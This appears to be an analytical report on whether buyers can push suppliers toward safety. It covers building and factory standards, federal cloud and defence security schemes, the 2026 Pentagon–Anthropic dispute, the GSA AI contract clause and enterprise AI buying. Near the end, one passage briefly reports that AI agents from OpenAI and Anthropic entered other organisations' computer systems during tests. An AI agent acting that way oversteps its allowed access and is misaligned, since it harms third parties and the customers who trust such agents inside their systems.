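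One study compared 26 cities that had adopted a green-building rule for municipal buildings with 180 that had not, matched by population and by the Toyota Prius's share of local cars, a rough measure of residents' environmental concern. For each year that a city's rule had been in force, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings for LEED certification than in the matched cities, nearly 30% of the average total of 7.4 for the whole period. In neighbouring cities with no rule of their own, each year of the nearby city's rule added 0.15 buildings, or 12% of the average total there.

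The paper's preferred explanation is that the rules broke a deadlock. A developer who wants a LEED building needs architects and contractors who know the standard, but few of them will study for the exam until developers ask for it. The rules made city governments guaranteed first customers. The number of newly accredited professionals rose faster in the cities with rules and in neighbouring cities. The effect was no larger in greener cities, which suggests that the rules didn't work mainly by making people more aware of green building.

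The evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. When Simcoe and Toffel followed the same cities before and after adoption, the estimated gain remained statistically significant in neighbouring cities but not in the adopting cities. Professionals in the neighbouring cities had also begun to seek accreditation at a faster rate before the rules took effect, perhaps because councils debate such rules in public first. A LEED registration only declares that a developer intends to seek the certificate. Buildings can earn points towards it for bicycle racks, and studies disagree about how much energy certified buildings save.

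Simcoe and Toffel also warn against expecting the same result elsewhere. Certified buildings rented for 3% to 5% more, so developers had their own reasons to want certification. The extra design and paperwork cost only about $30,000 for a typical project. LEED was also just emerging as the leading standard, and at that stage a large buyer's choice can determine which standard the market adopts.

### Codes of conduct in factories

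Companies also set conditions for their suppliers. In 2021 Rui Dai, Hao Liang and Lilian Ng reported that responsible corporate customers made their suppliers more responsible, but that suppliers had no such influence on customers. To test whether the customers caused the change, they compared customers where shareholder proposals on social responsibility had narrowly passed with those where they had narrowly failed. But much of their evidence comes from ratings, which may not reflect how a supplier treats its workers.

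Clothing brands began writing codes of conduct for their suppliers in the 1990s, after reports of abuse in factories. Nike's is the best studied. Richard Locke and colleagues analysed the company's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005, and found that monitoring alone had achieved little. Conditions improved considerably when Nike also helped factories schedule their work and raise quality. One likely reason is that a brand's ordering can cause the abuses its code forbids. If the brand changes a large order a week before the deadline, the factory can deliver on time only by making people work illegal overtime.

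Locke and colleagues also compared two Mexican factories that made similar clothes for Nike under the same code. The factories got similar scores from Nike's auditors, yet they treated their workers very differently. A buyer who relied on the scores would not have known which factory to reward.

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Brands and trade unions then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which differed from a code of conduct mainly in who could enforce it. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from any factory that refused to carry them out. Unions could take a brand that broke these promises to binding arbitration, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay more than $2 million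 to settle such a case. An ordinary code binds only the supplier, but under the Accord a brand that kept buying from a factory that refused repairs could also face a claim, which addresses the doubt about whether a screener will really refuse to buy.

The best test of enforcement in these factories is an experiment by Laura Boudreau. Bangladeshi law already required garment factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many ignored it. Working with a group of multinational brands, she randomly chose which of 84 factories would face enforcement first, which rules out a selection effect. Compliance rose in those factories and safety improved slightly, with no significant loss of efficiency. The gains came mainly from well-managed factories, so pressure from buyers may have the least effect where managers are least able to respond.

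### From guidance to a condition of sale

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, began in 2011 as White House guidance on how US agencies should approve cloud services. Few agencies could judge a cloud provider's security on their own, so they came to rely on a shared standard and on assessments that other agencies could reuse. Tillipman describes how approval became a practical necessity for selling cloud services to the government years before Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022.

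The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to companies that supply the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive but unclassified information. From the end of 2017, defence contractors holding such information had to follow 110 security controls, and the Pentagon largely took their word that they did. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined a group of contractors and found that they had not consistently applied the controls, including basic ones such as strong passwords.

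Self-attestation is weak because a contractor that admits to a gap may lose the contract, while one that overlooks it will probably face no consequences unless hackers get in. The False Claims Act makes a knowingly false statement risky, but only if someone discovers it. Under CMMC, contractors with the least sensitive information can still assess themselves, but many of those with more sensitive information need a certificate from an outside assessor or the government.

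Suppliers fought the change, and according to Tillipman their pressure narrowed CMMC and slowed its introduction for years, though they rarely gave up the Pentagon's business over it. Their lobbying suggests they expected outside checks to cost them much more than signing a form had. It does not show whether the checks prevent theft. The history of both schemes is better evidence that buyers can tighten a standard than that the standard made anyone safer.

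### One product or two

A condition on government sales changes what other customers receive only if the supplier doesn't make a separate version for the government. The usual example of success is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document how far their products met the standard, and other public bodies and large companies began to ask for the same document. Tillipman says that vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain two. Her account is plausible, but it doesn't include a comparison that would show how accessible the products would have become without the requirement.

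The vendor's choice depends on three costs. In a hypothetical example, a company sells a million copies of a program, a tenth of them to the government, and maintaining a second version costs $2 million.

| Extra cost of compliance per copy | Cost of one compliant version for everyone | Cost of a separate government version |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.5 million | $2.05 million |
| $5 | $5 million | $2.5 million |

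If compliance adds 50 cents to the cost of each copy, the supplier sells the compliant version to all customers. At $5 a copy, it sells that version only to the government, because a single version would be cheaper only if the government bought more than 60% of all copies. Accessible software is close to the first case, since copying a feature costs almost nothing once it is written. Cloud security is often closer to the second. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for American government customers, so the strictest federal requirements need not change the service other customers use.

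The hiring rule avoided this problem because it applied to the whole firm. A contractor had to write a plan for every workplace, including those that did no government work.

### How large, how strict and for how long

A buyer can ask more of a supplier when it accounts for a larger share of the supplier's sales. Federal, state and local governments account for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, according to a figure Simcoe and Toffel cite, so builders have good reason to learn what public clients want. By contrast, if fair hiring had been expensive, a firm with thousands of employees and a $60,000 federal contract could have given up the contract, or written a plan and changed nothing. Small buyers can make up for their size by acting together. Few brands alone could have forced a Bangladeshi factory to pay for structural repairs, but more than 200 signed the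 Accord.

Inspection helps most when the inspector can see the conduct itself. An engineer can tell whether a fire door is locked or a column is cracked. But a firm knows that an official judging whether it made a good-faith effort to recruit fairly will tend to rely on its documents.

Most of the changes were slow. In Miller's study, the black share of employees rose by only 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points a year, and the gains lasted better at workplaces that had been under contract longer. A buyer who drops a condition after a year or two may therefore see almost no change.

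Yet a purchasing condition that depends on one government's policy can end suddenly. On 21 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, and the Department of Labor stopped enforcing it. Some former contractors may keep their hiring methods, as those in Miller's study did. But the firms Miller studied left the scheme one at a time, while the government still promoted it. In 2025 the rule ended for all contractors at once, and the government reversed its demands. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new order requires contractors to certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate federal anti-discrimination law.

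## Governments as buyers of AI

When President Trump revoked the fair-hiring order, the federal government began asking its contractors for nearly the opposite. Governments that buy AI can likewise ask developers for more safeguards or for fewer. In 2026 the US defence department asked for fewer, and penalised Anthropic for refusing.

### How Anthropic lost the defence department

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025. That July it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

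The dispute was about Anthropic's usage policy, which restricts what customers may do with its models, unlike a frontier safety framework, which restricts the developer. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of the talks from a later court petition. In September 2025 the department insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill people without a human decision.

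In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on an appeals court's opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

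The next day, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government had historically kept that label for foreign adversaries (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). Hegseth formalized the decision on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

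The $200 million contract alone gave Anthropic little reason to give way. At its October 2026 run rate of $81 billion a year, the company took in that much in less than a day, although its sales were smaller in February. The designation put more of its business at risk because it also required military contractors, suppliers and partners to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. Anthropic says its exclusion lost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic made this estimate during a lawsuit, but even a fraction of it would far exceed the value of the contract.

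Anthropic still refused to drop the two limits. The earlier rule of thumb implies that it valued them very highly, expected the courts to undo most of the penalty, or both. A developer that markets itself on safety could lose employees and other customers by giving up limits it had defended in public.

### Two laws and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

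| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered by the law | An "adversary" compromises a national security system | "Any person" sabotages or otherwise manipulates a system |
| Effect on contractors | Had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic | Can be told to keep Claude out of their defence work |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
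| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |
| Position on 20 November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation temporarily in March and permanently in August. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports some of the evidence that persuaded her. Days before calling the company a danger, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its technology. The government had also continued to discuss possible work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. But Lin accepted that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

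The appeals court in Washington sided with the department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to block work the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". They also found that the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public statements about safety. The department had skipped the procedure the law requires before such a decision, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority considered this harmless.

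Neither court said that the department had to buy Claude, but they disagreed about what it could do beyond declining to buy. The appeals ruling has the wider implications for safety commitments, because the majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into its model, as other leading developers do. Anthropic argues that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That may overstate the danger, since the case arose from one developer's refusal of one term, and the department has little reason to exclude a developer whose limits it accepts. But investors who ask a developer to keep a usage limit now have to consider that the developer could lose a large customer over it.

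Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The panel's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

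On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His complaint is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that it had kept only two limits. Michael may have been describing the company's standard terms, and Anthropic has an interest in making its remaining limits look narrow.

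### Replacing a supplier and changing one

Michael told reporters that by 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the work on Maven, a military system built with the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He was one of the officials behind the exclusion, so he had reason to play down its drawbacks.

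Even with several rivals ready to replace Claude, the department took more than six months to switch, running past the 180-day period that ended on 2 September. American forces used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. Michael conceded that the department had made a mistake by relying on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. A buyer's threat to leave is believable only if it has another supplier to turn to, and the department has since signed up more.

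Replacing Claude had a selection effect. As a group, the department's suppliers now accept its terms more fully because the one that refused has gone. Finding a treatment effect requires looking at what each developer gave up.

| Developer | What it did | Sign that it changed its terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Kept two limits and lost the department's business | By its own account, dropped all its other limits for the department |
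| OpenAI | Signed a deal for classified systems on 27 February | New contract, but OpenAI says it kept two similar limits |
| Google | Updated its contract | Unclear which limits, if any, it gave up |
| xAI | Reportedly agreed before OpenAI | None known |

Anthropic made the clearest change when it loosened its terms for national security customers. This claim comes from the petition, but the appeals court also found it to be true. The company made the change during negotiations, before it was punished, and made no known further concessions afterward. Demands from a valued customer seem to have changed its behavior more than the penalty did, though it may have had nothing left that it was willing to concede.

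OpenAI's case is harder to judge. It announced its agreement on the day Trump banned Anthropic's products. Vesti.bg's *Сделка с Пентагона*, relaying CNN, quotes Altman as saying that the contract reflects two of OpenAI's principles: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force, including with autonomous weapons. He urged the department to offer the same terms to every developer. These limits sound almost identical to the ones Anthropic lost its contract over.

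One possible explanation is that OpenAI's limits follow existing law. Altman said the department already reflected the two principles in law and policy. According to ITZine's *OpenAI согласовало использование своих ИИ‑моделей в сети Пентагона*, the official Jeremy Lewin said the department's contracts refer to existing legal authorities and include safeguards that both sides agreed to. The government says it offered Anthropic the same terms.

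The wording of a surveillance ban would matter if the law or its interpretation changed. Suppose a developer's contract with a government department bans unlawful surveillance, and government lawyers later decide that a new kind of data collection is lawful. The department could then use the model for it. If the contract instead bans mass surveillance whether or not it is lawful, the department would need the developer's consent. A screener who checked only whether each contract mentioned surveillance would treat the two as equal.

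The department also wanted OpenAI to supply models that rarely refuse requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document obtained by The Intercept called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft from the department, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A Pentagon lawyer confirmed that the document was genuine but later withdrew the confirmation, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. OpenAI has not published the full contract. If its account is right, a developer can turn down a demand to weaken its safeguards and still keep the customer.

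There is too little public evidence to show that Google or xAI changed its behavior. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* reports that Google and OpenAI updated their contracts, which Anthropic refused to do, and that Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection have since signed similar agreements. Some of these companies may have had no limits that the Pentagon objected to, in which case agreeing to all lawful uses would not have changed their behavior.

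### A standard clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that agencies across the federal government use to buy goods and services. In March 2026, a week after the ban on Anthropic, it proposed terms for AI that resembled the defence department's. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the contractor's or the developer's own discretionary policies. In a commentary carried by Mondaq (2026), one law firm described the draft as turning the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for every AI vendor.

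Contractors would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the ban on refusals applied mainly to the layers around the model, such as its standing instructions, the filters that check requests, and the rules for customers. If an agency had lawfully asked for a ranking of a town's residents by their likely political views, the contractor would have had to switch off any filter that blocked the request, but would not have had to change a model that had learned in training to decline it.

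The law firm also noticed a contradiction in the draft clause. Developers make models decline some questions because the models answer them unreliably. A contractor that removed those refusals to comply with one part of the clause could have violated another part, which required truthful answers.

GSA published a second draft on 17 June and issued the final clause on 28 September. The main changes were as follows.

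| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for any lawful use | Included | Dropped | No reported return |
| Ban on refusals under suppliers' policies | Included | Dropped | No reported return |
| Where it applies | AI sold to the government or used by contractors in their work for it | Wherever a language model processes government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
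| Political content | Neutrality required, with diversity named as an "ideological dogma" | Neutrality required, with the diversity wording removed | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Ban removed | Contractors must use American systems as much as possible |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
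| Notice of weaker safeguards | Within seven days | Required | Within seven days |

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June draft dropped both the licence and the ban on refusals. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) confirms that GSA pulled back from the licence. Accounts of the final clause by FedScoop (*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), MeriTalk and lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026) mention neither provision. But the final clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms where the two conflict, so the supplier can't count on its standard usage policy to prevail in every dispute.

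### What the final clause says about safety

The government can run automated tests on a contractor's model for safety, bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". FedScoop's account mentions no minimum score. The March draft also let GSA choose its own benchmarks and keep them secret. The industry evidence suggests that a supplier has little reason to aim for an undisclosed standard, though it may take more care if it knows it could be tested at any time.

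A supplier could lose the government's business after a bad result, because the government can suspend use at any time. The financial penalty is otherwise modest. If the government ends an order because the supplier broke the terms, the supplier is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value, or $1 million on a $4 million order.

The duty to give notice is closer to what a safety screener would want. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails or the limits on its behaviour. A developer that quietly loosened its safeguards could put the contractors supplying its model to the government in breach, so they would have a reason to ask it about updates. But the duty concerns the product in use. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause would probably not have required notice, because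 it changed a company policy and left the safeguards on its existing models in place.

Contractors must also give the government the means to oversee a system, including a record of the steps it takes, and report most security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. These terms help protect the agency and its data, but they don't require a developer to publish a safety framework or have its model tested before release.

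### How suppliers changed the buyer's terms

GSA rewrote much of the clause after suppliers objected. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, commented on the March draft and again in August, asking GSA to clarify the scope, phase in the clause, and drop unworkable duties on developers of open-weight models. After receiving more than 75 comments that summer, GSA excluded contractors' internal tools and required contractors to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had similarly argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

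Open-weight developers got less than they wanted. Contractors must still pass the rules on foreign control down to developers that publish only their model's weights, and are exempt only when the developer also publishes the model's code and data. Companies had little time to prepare, because the clause took effect for new solicitations on 19 October, three weeks after GSA issued it. Existing contracts on GSA's main purchasing schedule will change later.

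GSA dropped the licence and the ban on refusals before any supplier had to change its products. The comments don't fully explain why. Between the March and June drafts, Judge Lin also ruled that the government's treatment of Anthropic was probably unlawful, which may have made GSA more cautious.

The final terms are also easy to reverse. GSA adopted them as a "class deviation", a policy that stands until the agency withdraws it or writes it into its regulations after another round of public comment. A later administration could bring back the ban on refusals or require independent safety testing instead.

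### Voluntary testing before release

In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. Under the order, as Tillipman describes it, the government develops classified tests, mainly concerning cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and developers can request that decision. They can also give the government up to 30 days' access before they release the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners.

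An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. After technology leaders objected, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, and Trump signed the shorter version twelve days later. Under the growth assumptions used earlier for Anthropic, delaying a model by three months would cost about $3.8 billion in lost revenue, compared with $0.4 billion for one month. The 30-day period could cost close to nothing, because the government can run its tests while the developer is still running its own.

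The order explicitly rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing. Tillipman argues that the government's purchasing power could still make the scheme compulsory for companies that want federal business, and describes three ways this could happen.

Congress could pass a law that requires agencies to buy only from developers that take part, as it did for accessible technology with Section 508. The White House could instead tell agencies to put the requirement into their purchasing rules and contracts. Individual agencies could also favour participating developers when they score bids, without any general rule. Main contractors could do the same when they choose whose model to build on.

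The White House has used the second route for other AI policies. After a 2025 order against "woke" AI, the Department of Energy made compliance with the order's principles "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, and applied the terms to subcontractors at every level. A presidential memorandum issued within days of the testing order directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its AI policies. These examples show how quickly a policy can become a contract term, but they concern political neutrality and national security policy, and by September GSA had removed most of the neutrality wording from its clause.

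The order directs agencies to set up the scheme, but developers can currently choose not to take part. Government testing of models is already established, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, and its predecessor have had agreements to test models since 2024. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Based on the history of FedRAMP and CMMC, Tillipman predicts that taking part will become a condition of sale, but the terms of the new scheme did not yet exist when she wrote in June.

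Her forecast is plausible because agencies are no better able to judge AI models than they were to judge cloud security, and no official wants to have chosen the model behind a serious cyberattack. An official who buys from a developer that took part can cite that participation to defend the choice. In March, CAISI agreed to support testing for USAi, the GSA platform on which agencies try out AI systems, so the testers and the buyers already work together.

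Such a requirement would be a weak safety screen, though. A developer could truthfully say that the government had tested its model, whatever the tests found. The "covered" label means a model is dangerous enough to need special handling, so it isn't evidence of good safeguards. Agencies that rewarded participation alone would give developers no reason to fix the problems testing revealed.

Tillipman objects that outsiders cannot see or challenge the standard. She would have CAISI publish a common testing method and accredit independent laboratories to run the tests. The NSA would only contribute details of secret threats, in a confidential annex. The test questions would also stay secret so that developers could not prepare their models for them. Private investors and buyers could use the results of such a system, but a classified designation is of no use to them.

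### Whether contracts explain who takes part

OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements since 2024, and by 5 May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had them too. Within days of the June order, OpenAI said it would give the government early access under the new scheme. Anthropic welcomed the order as "an important step" for American leadership in AI.

Tillipman attributes part of this enthusiasm to federal sales. All the leading developers want more government business, and they had just watched Anthropic lose its own. She also gives two reasons unrelated to contracts. Companies that join early can help write the rules, and a working voluntary scheme is their best argument against a compulsory one.

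The timing only partly supports her explanation. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the testing programme within about two months of Anthropic's designation, which fits a fear of losing sales. But Google and xAI had held defence contracts worth up to $200 million since the previous July without signing a testing agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs about a year before those contracts existed, though they may already have hoped for government business. Anthropic stayed in the programme after the defence department excluded it, when it had less to lose by leaving. It may have wanted to win back the government's trust or found the testing useful.

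All five participants sell to the government or want to, so there are no similar developers without that motive to compare them with.

It is also unclear whether the testing has led any developer to change a model or delay its release. A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government set up the new scheme. The tests continue, but outsiders can no longer compare the testers' findings with what the developer released.

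## Companies and consumers as buyers of AI

Governments buy only a small part of what AI developers sell. Anthropic reports in its prospectus that government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue. Its five largest customers provided about 25% in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Sacra, a technology research firm, puts total revenue for those months at $33.2 billion in its profile *Anthropic*, so without those five customers Anthropic would have lost about $8.3 billion.

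| Buyers who leave | Share of revenue | Revenue over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| All governments | Under 1% | Under $0.33 billion |
| One average top-five customer | 5% | $1.7 billion |
| All five | 25% | $8.3 billion |
| Customers who broke Anthropic's rules | 5% to 7% | $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion |

An average top-five customer is worth at least five times as much as all government contracts combined. Most other business customers are far smaller. About 11,900 customers spent $100,000 or more in the year to September, at an average of $2.2 million each. More than 700 of them would have to leave together to match the loss of one top-five customer.

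Losing a large customer would reduce Anthropic's profit by less than its revenue. Anthropic paid $5 billion for expensive short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, and if a large customer had left, Anthropic could have bought less capacity or sold it to someone else.

The last row of the table is Anthropic's estimate of what it earned from customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms. Many of these customers may be harmless, since the estimate includes breaches of purely commercial terms. But enforcing its rules strictly could cost Anthropic as much as losing one of its largest customers.

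### Customers with other interests

Anthropic does not name its five largest customers, as Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, but it does say that the cloud companies are among its customers. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power, sell Claude through their online marketplaces and develop competing models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

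These roles give cloud companies reasons to overlook a weak safety record. When a customer bought $100 of Claude through a cloud marketplace in 2025, the cloud company kept about $16, by Reuters' calculation. Anthropic also has a $110 billion computing contract with Amazon that runs until 2036. If Amazon stopped buying and selling Claude on safety grounds, it would lose its fees, reduce the value of its own shares and make it harder for Anthropic to pay its computing bills.

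Amazon also competes with Anthropic, though, and might gain by steering customers to its own models. If it dropped Claude, an outsider could not be sure that safety was the reason.

A safety condition for listing a model on these marketplaces could still be powerful, because 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 went through them. But the cloud companies would have to apply the same condition to their own models, and customers could avoid it by buying directly from Anthropic.

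### What companies ask before they buy

A company buying AI often sends the supplier a security questionnaire, negotiates how the supplier may store and use its data, and asks for certificates from outside auditors. One such certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for managing AI. The auditor checks that an organisation has procedures for assessing the risks of its AI, assigning responsibility and correcting problems.

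Amazon's cloud division announced in November 2024 that it had obtained the certificate, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Those dates don't show whether customers demanded it. Developers may also seek a certificate to prepare for regulation or improve their own procedures.

The standard doesn't set a minimum level of safety for a model or require a developer to pause under any condition. A buyer who relied on Anthropic's certificate would have had no warning that, thirteen months later, the company would drop its pledge to pause.

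Much current advice to buyers is about keeping their own business running. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* quotes Charles Radclyffe, who runs the software company EA Global AI. He recommends asking suppliers which partners they depend on and how much notice they give before major model changes. He also wants contracts to let customers leave with their data, prompts and workflows.

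Buyers have good reason to worry about losing access. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models. Jan Karstens, technology chief at the software company Avantra, told ITPro that the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone.

Earlier in the year, the automation company Zapier polled 500 American executives. According to ITPro, 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. When asked about being locked into a contract, 46% worried about moving their data and relying too much on one supplier, 41% about sudden price rises, and 37% about a single point of failure. Zapier sells software that connects different companies' tools, so it benefits from this kind of worry. The poll's questions were about dependence on suppliers, so they don't show how much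 executives care about catastrophic misuse.

Self-interest would lead most buyers to put privacy and reliability first. A bank suffers directly if its AI supplier leaks customer records or goes offline for a day. If a stranger uses the same model to help make a biological weapon, the bank bears only a tiny part of the harm, so it has little financial reason to pay more for a supplier that prevents it. Risks to the buyer and risks to others overlap when AI agents work inside a customer's systems, because an agent that ignores its instructions could damage the customer's business or break into another company's systems.

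Sharma recommends contract terms that would help a safety screener more. He advises companies buying AI to negotiate notice when a supplier materially changes the protections it promised, a right to have the problem fixed, and a way out of the contract where feasible. The notice requirement resembles the seven-day notice in GSA's clause, but a private buyer could write it to cover a safety policy as well as the product. If a few large customers had negotiated such terms before February 2026, Anthropic would have had to consider their right to leave before it dropped its pledge.

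Karstens prefers using several suppliers to sending them questionnaires. That advice is about reliability, but having several suppliers would also make a buyer's threat to leave over safety more believable. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic already, and move work between them as new releases change which model does a task best.

### Business customers after the designation

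In early 2026 the defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which tested how private customers would react when a powerful buyer turned against a developer. Some customers left at once. Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons for the department, said it would look for other suppliers and expected "minimal impacts". Contractors and federally funded laboratories were unsure what the order covered. R&D World's *Can your lab still use Claude?* describes teams freezing new uses of Claude, separating accounts by contract and testing alternatives.

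Microsoft kept working with Anthropic after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Pentagon, according to *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business impact than feared* (Gold, 2026). But Microsoft also sells Anthropic computing power, so it had its own reasons to keep the relationship going.

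Anthropic's executives described wider damage when they asked a court to block the designation. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* lists their claims:

| What happened | Amount |
|---|---|
| Talks with financial institutions disrupted | About $180 million |
| A partner chose a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project | Over $100 million in expected sales |
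| A contract paused | $15 million |
| A financial technology customer halved its contract | $5 million |

More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic to express what it called "deep fear, confusion and doubt". The company had a strong incentive to stress the harm in court. Most of the roughly $300 million in the table was business it had not yet won.

Other customers' spending soon far exceeded these losses. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. In April, Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

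Such rapid growth can hide customer departures. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reports that for every $100 customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same customers were spending about $900 by September 2026, even after counting those who had cut back or left. If 100 customers each spent $1, ten left in protest or fear, and the other 90 raised their spending to $10 each, total spending would still rise from $100 to $900. The figures therefore rule out a mass departure, but Anthropic may have lost a sizeable minority of customers or grown more slowly than it otherwise would have.

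The customers who hesitated were mostly afraid of the government's reaction. None of the cases Anthropic described involved a customer who thought Claude was unsafe. Their caution added to the penalty Anthropic faced for keeping two safety limits, so in this episode private buying power mainly worked against a safety commitment.

### Slower growth after the agent incidents

In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. This should have worried business customers more than a dispute about military contracts, because many were giving similar agents access to their own systems.

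Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after growing by 144% in the second. The slowdown is consistent with a loss of trust, but other explanations are at least as plausible. thezvi blames a period in which Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals', along with customers' objections to how long the company retained data from its Fable model. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without the cuts, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown.

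Buyers can switch AI developers for ordinary business reasons. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.
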